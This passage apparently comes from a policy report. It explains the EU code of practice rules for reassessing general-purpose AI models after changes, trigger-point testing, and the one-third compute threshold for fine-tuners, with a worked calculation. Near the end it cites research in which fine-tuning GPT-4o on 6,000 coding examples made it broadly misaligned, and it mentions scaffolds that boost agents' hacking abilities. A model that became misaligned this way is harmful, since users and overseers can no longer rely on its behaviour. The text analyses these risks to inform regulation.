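| The model's abilities or tendencies | Further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer |
| The way people use the model | A company builds it into a new kind of product |
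| Evidence from use | A serious incident or near miss with this model or a similar one |
| The quality of the tests | A much better evaluation method, or evidence that the old tests don't predict real behaviour |

The last row matters for elicitation because a provider may have to reassess a model that it hasn't changed. If researchers discover a scaffold that greatly improves agents' hacking abilities, the old score is no longer a good estimate of the best score the model can reach.

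When the provider itself makes a change that calls for an update, it must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the change. It can reuse parts of earlier assessments that still apply. It must also send an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

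Between full assessments, providers run lighter tests at "trigger points", which they can define by time, training computation, stage of development, user access or the tools available to the model. Providers that sign the code must describe and justify their trigger points in their safety frameworks and review those frameworks at least every 12 months. METR's (2025) template for such a framework includes trigger points, strong elicitation and safety margins.

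These rules sensibly fit the evidence that small changes can have large effects, but they leave a lot to the provider's judgment. The code doesn't define a material change by a number of points or training examples. A provider that doesn't test after a small update may never discover that the change was material. Running a short set of tests after every update, including some questions unrelated to the update's purpose, would reduce that risk at little cost.

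### When does someone who modifies a model become responsible for it?

The model's provider has the duty to reassess it. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, any further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider's duties continue however little computation the training takes.

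According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that fine-tunes the model becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training computation. Its duties, such as documenting the changes and the new training data, then cover only the modification.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, describes the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the company doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation the original training took, it uses one third of 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for a model with systemic risk and one third of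 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this threshold. Suppose that a company trains a model on 10 million tokens and that the model uses 100 billion of its weights for each token. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, the training takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 555,000 times as many as training on 10 million tokens takes. The company would have to train on about 5.6 trillion tokens to reach it. At Tinker's price for Kimi K3.1 Pro, training on 10 million tokens costs $320.

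A high threshold makes practical sense because thousands of companies and hobbyists fine-tune models, and most couldn't carry out a full risk assessment. The Commission aims to let them build on existing models without excessive regulation. The code also requires the original provider to use safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how it releases the model.

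But the amount of computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 coding examples, far too few to approach the threshold. A provider that follows the code would have to reassess its own model before releasing a version with a similar change, if the change materially affected the model's behaviour. A company that made such a change to a downloaded copy would normally not become a provider under the one-third rule, so the rule wouldn't require it to repeat any of the original tests.
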